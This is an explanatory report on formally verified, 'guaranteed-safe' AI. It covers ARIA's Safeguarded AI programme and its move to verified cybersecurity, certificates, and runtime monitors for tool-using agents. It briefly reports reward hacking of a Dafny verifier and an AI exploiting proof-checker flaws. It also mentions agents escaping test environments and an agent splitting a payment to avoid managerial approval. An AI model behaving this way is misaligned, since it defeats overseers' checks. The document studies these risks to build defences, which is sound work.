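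The foundation also has to handle several kinds of uncertainty. ARIA's explanation of the mathematics covers randomness, nondeterminism and partiality. Partiality means that a step of the model may return nothing, for example because a calculation never finishes. The set of possible next states can then be empty, or the probabilities can add up to less than 1. The call suggests credal sets as a starting point for combining randomness with nondeterminism.

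Combining random choices with choices the model leaves open takes care, because the order of events matters. Suppose the controller tosses a coin to decide which of two pumps to run, and the model leaves open which pump a power cut will hit. If the power cut can follow the toss, in the worst case it always hits the running pump, but if it has to come first, it hits the running pump only half the time. A modelling language has to let engineers specify which order they mean.

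ARIA's list of funded projects names 22 theory projects and still describes a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages as their "intended output".

### Joining two components

Ammann expects the foundation to come from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. Circuits, Petri nets and program syntax trees are all diagrams of objects related by rules, so one set of rules for joining diagrams might work for all of them.

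Suppose a basin upstream feeds the water tank from earlier, and both have the same floor area. Each minute, a quarter of the basin's water flows into the tank, and the river adds r metres to the basin. If the basin's depth is b, its next depth is 0.75b + r and its outflow is 0.25b. Engineers can check the two components separately and then check the join:

- **Basin.** Assume that the river adds at most 1 metre a minute. If the depth starts at or below 4 metres, it is at most 3 + 1 = 4 a minute later, and the outflow is at most 1.
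- **Tank.** Assume that at most 1 metre a minute flows in. By the earlier proof, a level at or below 9 metres stays there.
- **Join.** The basin guarantees an outflow of at most 1, which is what the tank assumes about its inflow.

The tank therefore never passes 9 metres as long as the river adds at most 1 metre a minute to the basin. The joined system has its own assumption and guarantee, so engineers can connect it to a third component in the same way. If each component had 1,000 possible states, checking them separately would mean checking 2,000 states instead of a million pairs. Engineers could also replace the basin with any other that meets the same guarantee, and the tank's proof would still hold.

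Amir Pnueli formulated this method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, in 1985. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) expresses it using category theory, so that the same rule for joining components covers many kinds of system. Depending on the system, a step can be a next state, a set of next states or a probability distribution. A second rule carries a certificate from a simplified model to a detailed one, much as a sound abstraction does.

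When two random components run side by side, the standard construction multiplies their probabilities, so modellers have to add any shared cause of failure, such as a common power supply, as a third component connected to both.

Capucci and Myers also treat differential equations, where a step is a rate of change. Here the certificates are Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system settles after a disturbance. A Lyapunov function behaves like energy. It is zero only at the resting point, and it falls everywhere else unless an outside input adds to it. Suppose two pressure regulators stand in series, with energies E₁ and E₂. Each loses energy at a rate equal to its current energy, and the second also picks up 0.25E₁ from the first. Without outside input, the total changes at the rate

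−E₁ + 0.25E₁ − E₂ = −0.75E₁ − E₂,

so it falls until both regulators are at rest. If the second picked up 4E₁ instead, the total could rise for a while, and it would fail as a certificate even though the system still settles. The engineers would have to give the first regulator more weight, for example by using 5E₁ + E₂. Capucci and Myers likewise require a check that enough "slack" remains after each join.

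Control theorists already knew that such systems can be joined in series. Capucci and Myers add a common algebra, but they had to build a separate version of it for Lyapunov functions, which did not quite fit. This suggests that a single foundation for everything on ARIA's list will be hard to find. Their paper contains no software and leaves practical tools to future work.

### Probabilistic programs

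The main alternative starts from programming languages. A probabilistic program is ordinary code with two extra instructions, one that draws a random value and one that takes an observation into account. For the pump with a backup, the program might draw a fault with probability 0.002 in each step and, if there is a fault, have the backup start with probability 0.99. The same program can be used to calculate the probability that the main pump has failed, given an alarm.

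Many more people can write code than can use category theory, and language models write code well. In its call, ARIA welcomed extensions of probabilistic programming and noted that a language model can be treated as a probabilistic program. But an ordinary probabilistic program assigns one probability to each outcome, so it needs further instructions for values that the engineers want to leave open. Programs also handle continuous physics awkwardly. One that advances a tank's water level in one-minute steps does not show whether the tank overflowed between steps. Many tools also give only an estimate of the answer, which they get by running the program repeatedly.

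The two approaches overlap. Several of ARIA's theory teams study probability using category theory, and one is developing type systems for probabilistic programs, which would let a compiler check some of the programs' properties automatically.

### A certificate for a random system

In any of these languages, a verifier needs evidence that a policy meets its specification. For a random system, the evidence can be a single function V that assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

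1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
3. From any state where the system is still running, the average value of V after one step is no higher than its current value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start. If we stop the system as soon as it reaches an unsafe state, the average of V can never exceed its starting value. If the system reaches an unsafe state with probability p, those runs alone contribute at least p × 1 to the average, so p cannot exceed the starting value. Mathematicians call such a function a supermartingale.

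Suppose the water in a small tank starts at 2 metres and rises or falls by 1 metre each hour with equal probability. The process ends when the tank is empty or when the water reaches 10 metres, which is unsafe. Try V(x) = x/10. It is never negative, it equals 1 at 10 metres, and its average after one step is

½ × (x + 1)/10 + ½ × (x − 1)/10 = x/10.

The certificate is valid, and the chance of reaching 10 metres is at most 2/10. In this case the chance is exactly 0.2, because the process is certain to end, V is 0 at one end and 1 at the other, and the average of V never changes.

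A dishonest or careless prover might offer V(x) = (x/10)², which would put the risk at 0.04. This function meets the first two conditions. But from 2 metres the water goes to 1 or 3 metres, where V is 0.01 or 0.09. The average of these is 0.05, which is higher than the 0.04 at 2 metres, so the checker rejects V. The checker only has to look one step ahead from each of the nine levels from 1 to 9 metres, although the guarantee covers runs of any length.

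The same certificate can cover Knightian uncertainty. Suppose the engineers know only that the chance of a rise lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and that it may change from hour to hour. The average of x/10 never increases, so the bound of 0.2 holds for the whole range. If the chance were always 0.4, the true risk would be only about 0.022. Proving that figure would take a more complicated function that few people would guess, (1.5ˣ − 1)/(1.5¹⁰ − 1).

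### Networks that propose certificates

For a real controller, a suitable function may be far too complicated to write by hand. A neural network can propose one, because the proof depends only on whether the function meets the conditions. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, used this method on hardware designs, in work that ARIA partly funded:

1. A simulator runs the design from random starting points and records its steps.
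2. A small network trains until it meets the certificate's conditions on every recorded step.
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, looks for any possible step that breaks a condition.
4. If the solver finds one, the network trains on it and the cycle repeats. If the solver proves that no such step exists, the certificate is valid.

One example is a buffer that repeatedly fills with seven packets and then empties. The designers want to prove that it will always become full again. The network's output is 14 just after the buffer stops being full, and it falls by one each clock cycle until the buffer is full again. A whole number with a lower limit cannot fall forever, so the buffer must eventually fill. Unlike the function for the random walk, which limited the chance of something bad, this certificate shows that something good keeps happening.

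The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 8 and 5 neurons, but they completed 180 of 194 verification tasks within five hours each. The better of two commercial tools completed 156, and the two leading academic tools completed 117 and 57. The method failed on all ten tasks for one design, a VGA display controller, because training got stuck. Such a failure wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee. The better commercial tool completed all ten of those tasks.

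Training took less time than checking on 97% of the tasks, so faster solvers may do more to extend the method than better networks. Solvers are also large programs, so people who rely on one directly are trusting much more than a few hundred lines of code. ARIA's call lists a remedy in which the solver writes out its reasoning in a standard format that a small program can check.

These results concern parts of circuits, where the model is the design itself. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) deals with neural networks that control noisy physical systems, and trains a certificate along with the policy. The certificate bounds the probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states, with no time limit. The paper tests the method on three tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems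 with Formal Guarantees* (2023) breaks a longer job into such tasks and combines their guarantees. The risks add up, so if each of five stages has a failure risk of at most 2%, the guaranteed limit for the whole job is only about 10%. By comparison, ARIA sought languages for reasoning about the internal structure of networks with 100 million parameters in its call.

### CatColab

The most visible tool from the categorical approach is CatColab, a website where people build models together. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version, which was not yet ready for general use. According to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026), users can now join Petri nets by sharing places, and join stock-flow diagrams, which show quantities building up and draining away, by sharing stocks. They can also build, join and simulate polynomial differential equations.

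One CatColab example uses the same predator-prey diagram twice, first for rabbits eating grass and then for foxes eating rabbits. The user declares that the predator in the first copy is the prey in the second, and CatColab joins the diagrams there. At the water plant, one team could model the river and another the tank, with the flow between them as a shared variable.

The institute wants people to be able to combine models written in different notations, but so far it has described joining only models in the same notation. In June 2026, it was still planning simulations of individual agents and of partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary across space as well as time. The following month, *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* (Cuffaro, 2026) presented work on connecting a program for such equations. The new features help people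 build and simulate models, but they do not prove that a model meets a safety specification.

### A store that checks proofs

Ammann also plans a database for models, specifications and certificates, in which many AI agents could work at once. To change a model, an agent might have to supply a proof, which the database would check before accepting the change.

Suppose new gauges show that up to 1.2 metres a minute can flow into the large tank, and an agent tries to change the figure in the model from 1 to 1.2. The stored certificate puts the ceiling at 9 metres, but a tank at 8 metres could now reach 9.2, so the store refuses the change and returns this case as a counterexample. The agent then submits the new figure with a new certificate that puts the ceiling at 9.2 metres. From that level, with the drain open, the tank falls to at most 9.2 − 2 + 1.2 = 8.4 metres. The ceiling is still below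 10 metres, so the store accepts both the figure and the certificate. It does not have to recheck the proof about the basin.

If no valid certificate existed for the higher inflow, the store should still record the measurement and withdraw the guarantee. The gauges would still be right, so refusing the figure would preserve a false guarantee. Ammann's plan includes separate branches for work in progress, which could hold the new figure while agents look for a safer controller, but operators would need to know at once that the old certificate no longer applied.

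Merging branches creates another problem. Suppose one agent makes the change above while another, working on its own copy, lowers the permitted level from 10 metres to 9.1 to protect a new sensor. Each change is safe by itself, but together they allow the water to reach 9.2 metres. Software that merges text files could accept both, because they affect different lines. The planned store would report that the merged model breaks the limit.

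Most of this is still a goal. In its 2025 call for the database and its interfaces, ARIA asked developers to begin by working out detailed requirements with the theory teams. It wanted the database to accept several existing kinds of certificate, including neural certificates and Lean proofs, and to return useful counterexamples. It also suggested that the software might package a verified neural controller for use, with strong assurance that the installed program computes exactly the function the verifier checked.

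## 2024 to 2026: the research agenda, the UK programme and its change of course

The modelling languages and the proof-checking store are parts of Safeguarded AI, the £59m programme that ARIA launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. The goal in Dalrymple's original programme thesis, published that February, was a demonstration in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds, such as balancing an electricity grid. The demonstration had to show an AI system with a proven limit on risk performing better than existing operations and coping better with disturbances.

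### The gatekeeper plan

The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) called the programme's central idea, the gatekeeper, a "digital sentinel" that keeps other AI agents within their guardrails. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) likewise describes an AI that understands and reduces the risks of other agents. Both descriptions suggest a guard watching another AI at work. In the thesis, the gatekeeper is mostly a procedure for producing AI systems that people can check before they use them. For a large battery on the grid, it might work like this:

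1. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) read the network's records and draft a world model of demand, wind and equipment faults. They also help the operators write a specification, for example that the controller may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a blackout. Engineers review every change.
2. Another frontier model goes through a form of reinforcement learning that turns it into a network which is easy to verify. This network decides when the battery charges.
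3. A third model searches for a proof that the limit holds under all the conditions the world model allows.
4. A proof checker, itself formally verified, examines the proof. The operators install the network only if the checker accepts it.

Dalrymple wanted to restrict the step 1 models to roughly human ability but allowed the controller and the proof search to be far more capable. This makes sense because only the step 1 models produce work that people have to judge for themselves.

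The thesis divided the work into three areas, and each had to answer an objection.

| Area | Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | Experts who are not mathematicians use a tool to build models and specifications, and models from different fields work together |
| Machine learning | An AI system that provably meets a specification could not compete economically | In simulation, a learned controller with a proven limit on risk beats uncertified ones on performance and resilience |
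| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation keeps one running in everyday operation |

Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the call for the database and its interfaces, gives a budget of £14.2m for three to six teams. The projects would last 27 or 30 months, and ARIA would decide after the first 12 whether to continue. ARIA reserved £18m for one non-profit organisation to work on machine learning. In the first phase, ARIA (2025) offered grants to up to five teams, who would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would then work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA asked applicants to propose the technical milestones, so the tests in the table are the clearest standard for judging the programme.

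Dalrymple wanted the tools to be open source, so that rivals could use them to check each other's certificates. But the machine-learning team would work behind strict security and keep most of its methods secret, because a reliable way to make AI follow any specification would also work for a harmful one.

A revision of the thesis later in 2024 relaxed the guarantee. The machine-learning team could now use estimates that are guaranteed to become correct only as computing grows without limit, provided it also trained them against adversaries. Dalrymple placed the new range at levels 7 to 9 on the 2024 paper's scale for verifiers. The change allowed more methods, but a system verified only to level 8 might have no figure for its remaining risk, let alone the proven limit required by the table.

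### Why a demonstration might persuade rivals

Dalrymple hoped the results would change what competing AI developers thought was in their interest. Suppose two developers can either race ahead or use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. If both use gatekeepers, each gains 6, and if both race, each gains 2. If only one races, the other gains nothing.

The outcome depends on how much a developer gains by racing alone. If the gain is 8, racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, so an agreement would collapse. If it is 5, neither developer gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. Each would still need some assurance that the other will keep it, because racing is the better choice if the other races.

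In the thesis, Dalrymple argues that developers could reach the second situation if the gatekeeper route makes it safe to release superhuman AI within 15 years and delivers more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way. A chart in the revised thesis puts current perceptions at 30 years and 3%, and the hoped-for perceptions after a successful programme at 13 years and 6%. These figures come from a deliberately simplified model. Shifting perceptions that far also takes a consensus among scientists, which a single well-run battery might not create.

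### Energy, business processes and medicines

The 2024 paper's examples include translating code, driving cars and screening DNA orders. For the programme, Dalrymple looked for fields where scientists already understand the basic processes, small errors in the starting data do not ruin predictions, and the difficulty comes mainly from how many parts interact. Each field also needed an existing method to compare against and problems of increasing size. Grid control fits well, since a team could start with one street and work up to a region. These criteria exclude unfamiliar viruses and chatbots, so even complete success would have done little to answer the critics who raised those cases.

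ARIA had funded nine teams by April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford (2025). In this first phase, the teams were to find out what potential users needed, gather data, and draft models and specifications by hand before the programme's tools were ready. After public feedback, Dalrymple moved this work earlier so that it could influence the design of the tools.

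One Oxford project, SAGEflex, deals with the energy grid. The other, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, is about AI systems that analyse or run business processes. It set out to build probabilistic models of these processes and to use PRISM, a set of verification tools, to test automated systems against safety benchmarks.

ARIA has reported the most about SAILS, a project on medicine supply led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply processes, and identified the most promising uses for the approach. ARIA says the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI systems. This work is useful preparation, particularly because critics doubted that anyone could write realistic models. But ARIA reports no verified controller and no measured reduction in shortages, so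 the project has not yet shown that a guarantee helps deliver medicines.

### November 2025: the end of the machine-learning track

ARIA stopped the selection for the £18m award shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple says he had thought it more likely than not that no team would win. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed, and ARIA redirected the money to the tools.

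Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, showed the same trend. Dalrymple now expected commercial developers to produce many of the necessary abilities anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. He also hoped that these developers would train their models on the open-source tools, because a proof must be correct in every case, which makes a proof checker harder to game than a set of tests.

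Later results support him on the search for proofs but are less reassuring about training, since a model rewarded for passing the Dafny verifier learned to exploit weak specifications. Commercial developers also have less reason to do other parts of the cancelled work, because they profit from models that write good code but may gain little from training a grid controller to be easy to verify. The original plan made one team responsible for showing that such a controller could compete with an uncertified one, but no team had that job after November 2025.

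### From gatekeepers to secure software

ARIA next cancelled the second phase of applications, in which teams would have built systems for physical industries. Teams in the first phase could finish their projects, and ARIA considered extending a few of them. New applications would focus on cybersecurity.

In the first phase, ARIA wanted to show people a way of using AI that carried much less risk than an open-ended chat service. This would protect the public only if dangerous AI was hard to get by other routes, as ARIA had assumed. In its announcement, ARIA writes that rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". (Dual-use technology has both beneficial and harmful uses.) ARIA does not say which releases falsified the hypothesis, and fast progress alone would not have done so, since a developer can keep a powerful model private.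 But if such AI is openly available, it does follow that defenders have to strengthen the targets, because a gatekeeper around one AI system does not stop an attacker who uses another.

Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In a new thesis of May 2026, Ammann gave a further reason for the change, which was that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The 2024 plan needed rivals to cooperate, but a water company, for example, can install secure software without a treaty.

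The new thesis starts from the gap between writing software and checking it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The programme now aims to let large numbers of AI agents write models, code and proofs, with people directing and auditing them. Energy, transport and medical devices remain on the list of applications, but for later, as the tools improve. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. The programme ends in late 2027. (ARIA also renumbered its areas, so "Technical Area 2" means machine learning in older documents and applications in newer ones.)

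The choice of cybersecurity now looks timely. In the call for proposals, Ammann reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. In October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

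### A helicopter and a microkernel

ARIA's main precedent is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run from 2012 to 2017 by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software for vehicles including a crewed helicopter. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter by Ammann in SoTA Letters, reports that expert attackers could not break the software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, has since become ARIA's chief executive.

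One of the verified components was seL4, the operating system kernel that Tegmark and Omohundro had cited. It is a microkernel, a small core that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. An attacker who takes over a helicopter's camera software cannot reach the flight controls if the microkernel works as specified and the engineers have given the camera software no access to those controls. The engineers don't have to prove anything about the camera software, just as nobody had to trust the AI system behind the gate at the water tank.

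HACMS is good evidence for software verification because skilled people tried to break the verified software on real vehicles, but it is much weaker evidence for the original gatekeeper plan. The proofs covered only the software's behaviour, so they did not show that the helicopter would survive a storm or an engine failure. A guarantee for the grid would have needed a world model of weather and demand, with probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, and HACMS did not test such a model.

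The older results also took a great deal of labour. Verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or about 340 lines per person-year. At that pace, a million-line program would take about 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because the effort has tended to grow faster than the code. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof. Ammann's case for the new programme depends on AI reducing the amount of work required.

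She also limits the claim to what she calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist only of sending data to a machine. Such attacks work by making code do something its designers did not intend, so a complete proof would rule them out. The claim does not cover deception of staff, wrong settings, tampering with suppliers or physical side channels (signals such as power use that leak secrets). By the call's estimates, pure cyber accounts for only 30% to 40% of the cost of attacks. Even for pure cyber, a complete proof is hard to achieve. Rowhammer, for example, uses only software but breaks an assumption about memory that most proofs rely on. The call therefore encourages teams to extend their proofs down to the compiled program, the processor's instructions and eventually the circuits.

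### Eight projects and a red team

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for three to six "blue teams" to build and verify security software, and one independent "red team" to attack it. It later backed eight projects with £22m. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. A further round of applications opened in September with a deadline of 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect, so more projects may follow.

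Under the terms of the call, each project works in eight-week cycles. The blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The red team can watch the work throughout, so it can prepare before its week of attacks. For a project starting on 1 September 2026, the first week of attacks falls in mid-October, and there is time for seven or eight cycles before the programme closes at the end of November 2027.

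One of the call's sample targets is a verified control plane for WireGuard, widely used software for encrypted connections. The control plane decides which devices may connect to which. Suppose a thief steals an engineer's laptop from a water company, and the company cancels the laptop's access. Attackers might look for a way to reconnect it, so the proof would have to show that the laptop can no longer reach the pumping stations, and that no later sequence of key changes and policy updates lets it back in.

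The proof would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that the company knows who owns each device. If the thief phones the help desk, pretends to be the engineer and registers a new laptop, the control plane will let that laptop in. A red team can also look for events that the specification leaves out, such as a station that stays offline for a week and misses the cancellation.

A week without a successful attack shows only that these attackers did not succeed in the time they had. Ammann planned for one red team to deal with three to five blue teams at once, so eight projects could leave it less time for each. But the proof rules out every violation of the specification if its assumptions hold, and the red team concentrates on whether the specification and assumptions are right. ARIA also requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, so others can keep looking for flaws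 after the week ends.

Team size and project length give a rough way to measure how much AI speeds up verification. Blue teams typically have two to four people, and the longest projects last 15 months, so a team of four supplies five person-years. At the pace of seL4, that team could verify about 1,700 lines. If it verified 20,000 lines of comparable difficulty, it would have worked about 12 times as fast. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing per cycle on average, or up to £1.4m over seven cycles, from a grant of £2.5m to £3.5m. Any saving in labour therefore comes with a substantial computing cost, though that cost may fall.

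ARIA also judges projects on whether their software is adopted. If a team has made no move towards using or selling its software within a year of finishing, ARIA may take over the commercial rights or require the team to release the software. Even a perfect replacement for a vulnerable component gives no protection until operators install it, and power stations and water companies are slow to change software that has to run without interruption.

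### The 2024 milestones in late 2026

Automated proving has gone better than the rest of the agenda. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with formal proofs. The 82% success rate in Dafny that Tegmark reported came from tests of off-the-shelf models on 12,504 specifications in three languages. In her letter, Ammann gives a more practical example from early 2026. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

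The zlib result is impressive because the library is in almost every computer, but the theorem by itself requires rather little. A program that left every file unchanged, both when compressing and when decompressing, would satisfy it without compressing anything. The theorem also covers only files that the program compressed itself, while an attacker would send one crafted by hand. Further theorems could deal with both points, but someone has to think of them.

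More automated proving also makes the reliability of proof checkers more important. An AI system that keeps searching for anything the checker will accept may find a flaw in the checker and "prove" something false. The call therefore lists the proof software among its targets.

The tools are unfinished but still have time on the timeline in the 2024 table. ARIA has fully funded this area, and CatColab is already in use. No one has yet shown that ordinary experts can use the common language and the proof-checking store to specify safety across several fields.

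ARIA cancelled the machine-learning milestone before anyone attempted it, so the cancellation neither supports nor answers the objection that certified controllers cannot compete with uncertified ones. ARIA has not announced any organisation that uses a gatekeeper-approved AI system in everyday operation. If a cybersecurity team gets its component into wide use, that would show that people will adopt verified software written with AI, but not whether a grid operator would trust a learned controller on the basis of a world model.

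Redirecting the money was reasonable given how quickly general-purpose models learned to write proofs. The drawback is that the programme now tests proofs about software, which were already the strongest part of guaranteed-safe AI, when the disputed part was always the model of the physical world. Software has exact rules, and HACMS had shown that formally verified software can withstand attack.

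### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025), includes verification in a broader agenda. The paper came out of a conference in Singapore and divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. Russell and Tegmark co-authored both this paper and the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI.

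Most of ARIA's original plan falls under what the Consensus calls development, which includes specifying what a system should do and verifying that it does it. Runtime monitors and backup controllers fall under control. The plan offered less on risk assessment, such as measuring what a new model can do or how people might misuse it. Dalrymple had criticised such evaluations as weak grounds for confidence, but METR's evaluations helped persuade him to change the programme. The Consensus recommends defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections back each other up, and does not require a proof before AI is used.

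The 2026 programme fits that advice more closely. Verified components would reduce one class of attacks, while staff training, monitoring and physical security would deal with the others. The Consensus also aims to identify research that competitors could share because it benefits all of them. Open proof tools are a good candidate because governments could use them to check foreign-made firewalls.

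## Language-model assistants and general agents

ARIA's cybersecurity teams verify components that each do one job. Most people use AI as chatbots that answer almost any question, and increasingly as agents, which are language models that can also send emails, run code or spend money. In 2026 AI developers reported that agents had got out of their test environments and acted on outside systems, so whether guarantees can cover agents is a pressing question.

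### A chatbot that must never give harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues use this requirement as an example of a specification that is hard to write. Suppose someone asks how much paracetamol to take for a headache. The standard advice for adults is two 500-milligram tablets, up to four times a day. That dose could badly hurt someone who already takes a cold remedy containing paracetamol or who has liver damage, and the conversation may not mention either.

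A world model would have to cover the reader's health, their other medicines and what they do with the advice. If it doesn't specify these, it has to allow for a reader with a damaged liver, and the verifier rejects the answer. A specification that only limits the probability of harm is less strict. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 of the people who ask, and the answer would harm one in 200. The chatbot could first ask about other medicines and liver disease. If its questions identify 95% of the people at risk, the answer would still harm about one in 4,000, which is above the limit. Nobody could check these figures without data on who asks. Refusing to answer can also cause harm, because a person in pain may turn to a worse source.

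The 2024 paper's examples include a medical diagnosis agent, whose world model would describe human physiology and the external causes of disease. The example does not explain how to build that model.

A specification could forbid only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. This would require no model of the reader, but designers would have to extract those beliefs from a neural network. If they trained a second network to detect beliefs, a proof could show only that the detector had not flagged the advice. A chatbot that wrongly believed the dose was safe would also satisfy the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people disagree about borderline cases of harm, and that similar problems affect rules against lying or in favour of following instructions. Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate the probability that each answer causes harm, which avoids the need to define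 harm formally but does not prove that the answer is safe.

### Four things to verify

Engineers can aim for something narrower than a guarantee about everything a chatbot says. What they need depends on what they try to verify.

| Object | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| The network | None for claims about its text; a model of readers for claims about harm | A property of the output for every possible prompt |
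| One answer | Usually none | The question, stated so precisely that a program can check the answer |
| One action through a tool | What the tool does | Which actions the rules allow, given what the agent has already done |
| A program or plan | What each instruction or tool can return | What must be true of every possible run |

A proof about the network would be the most general, but it is out of reach for large models. Even "never print this password" is hard to prove, because there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) mentions work by Gross and colleagues that obtained strong guarantees by looking inside networks, but notes that their method did not yet scale to the models in its own experiments. A short filter that deletes the password from every answer gives the same guarantee without any proof about the network. (The network could still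 print the password backwards, but the original specification allowed that as well.)

### Answers that come with a proof

A simple program can check the answers to some questions. If a model is asked for the largest whole number that divides both 212 and 159, it could reply "53" and add that 212 − 159 = 53. The program confirms that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 53, so it can't be larger than 53.

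Amit and colleagues train "self-proving models" to supply such evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that a fixed, hand-written verifier questions the model about each answer during use. In the underlying theory, a verifier is sound if no strategy can make it accept a wrong answer with more than a small probability. As with a proof checker, this protection does not depend on how the model was trained, so a badly trained model is useless but still unlikely to get a wrong answer accepted.

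Nobody can write such a verifier for the paracetamol question. *Neural Interactive Proofs* uses learned verifiers, which could extend the idea to more questions but can make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* studies checking by people, who can also make mistakes. It distinguishes a limit on errors that holds for every strategy the model might use from an average over typical tasks. For example, a reader might catch 99% of false sums but only half of false citations. If most errors are in sums, the reader's average catch rate is high, but an untrustworthy model could put all its errors in the citations.

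### Paying an invoice

Actions are easier to specify than advice because an agent usually acts through tools with a fixed set of inputs. Suppose a company's agent receives an email asking it to pay Hartley Plumbing £4,800. Company policy allows it to pay approved suppliers for work the company has ordered, but a manager has to approve anything above £5,000. A formal check might go as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the agent, a language model translates the policy into logical rules, and an employee reads them. Nobody has proved that the rules mean the same as the policy.
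2. The agent reads the invoice and proposes an action: pay Hartley £4,800 for order 311. Nobody has proved that it read the invoice correctly.
3. A monitor looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as whether Hartley is an approved supplier. The company's records may be wrong, and if a language model does the looking up, it may misread them.
4. A program compares the proposed action with the rules. Logic settles this step completely, provided that the program itself is correct.
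5. If the action passes, the payment tool sends the money. Otherwise the agent receives a refusal and a reason. Nobody has proved that the tool does what its description says, for example that it pays only once.

A fraudster might send a copy of the invoice with a different account number. The check stops this if the rules take account numbers only from the supplier records, but not if the fraudster has already persuaded someone to change those records.

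A rule about single payments would also let the agent split a £9,600 invoice into two payments of £4,800 and avoid the manager. To prevent this, the rules have to cover the whole sequence of actions. In the notation of He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, one such rule might be

∀ c : Pay. ∃ c′ : Get-Order. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.order = c.order ∧ c′.result ⇝ c.amount.

Every payment c must come after (≺) a lookup c′ of the same order, and the amount must use data from that lookup (⇝). This stops the agent from making up an amount, but the agent could still pay twice after one lookup, or double the right amount, since the doubled amount also uses the data. The company would need further rules to prevent these errors.

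The monitor can enforce rules only about things it records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent behaviour from two security benchmarks under several sets of rules. It concluded that the value of formal monitoring depends as much on what the record contains as on what the rule language can express. If the company's log shows each account number but not where the agent found it, no monitor can enforce a rule against taking account numbers from emails.

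### Rules written by people and by language models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives users a small language for writing safety rules for agents. Each rule consists of an event, a condition and a response. One example applies before any bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and requires the user's confirmation if not. The rules prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by code-executing agents and all hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task. They also kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds. But someone has to write ordinary code to determine whether the recipient is a family member, and the rule is only as reliable as that code.

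Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught about 71% of the hazards in the robot tasks and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract temporal-logic rules from policy documents. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, the system learns a weight for each one and allows an action if the action's overall score is high enough. It detected 90.1% of rule violations and raised false alarms in 4.8% of cases. Although the rules are formal, the system does not provide a guarantee in the 2024 paper's stronger sense because its verdict is statistical.

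Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and found that writing the specification was the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. They also rated the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, because each claim rested on one or two studies in narrow fields.

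### What a proof adds

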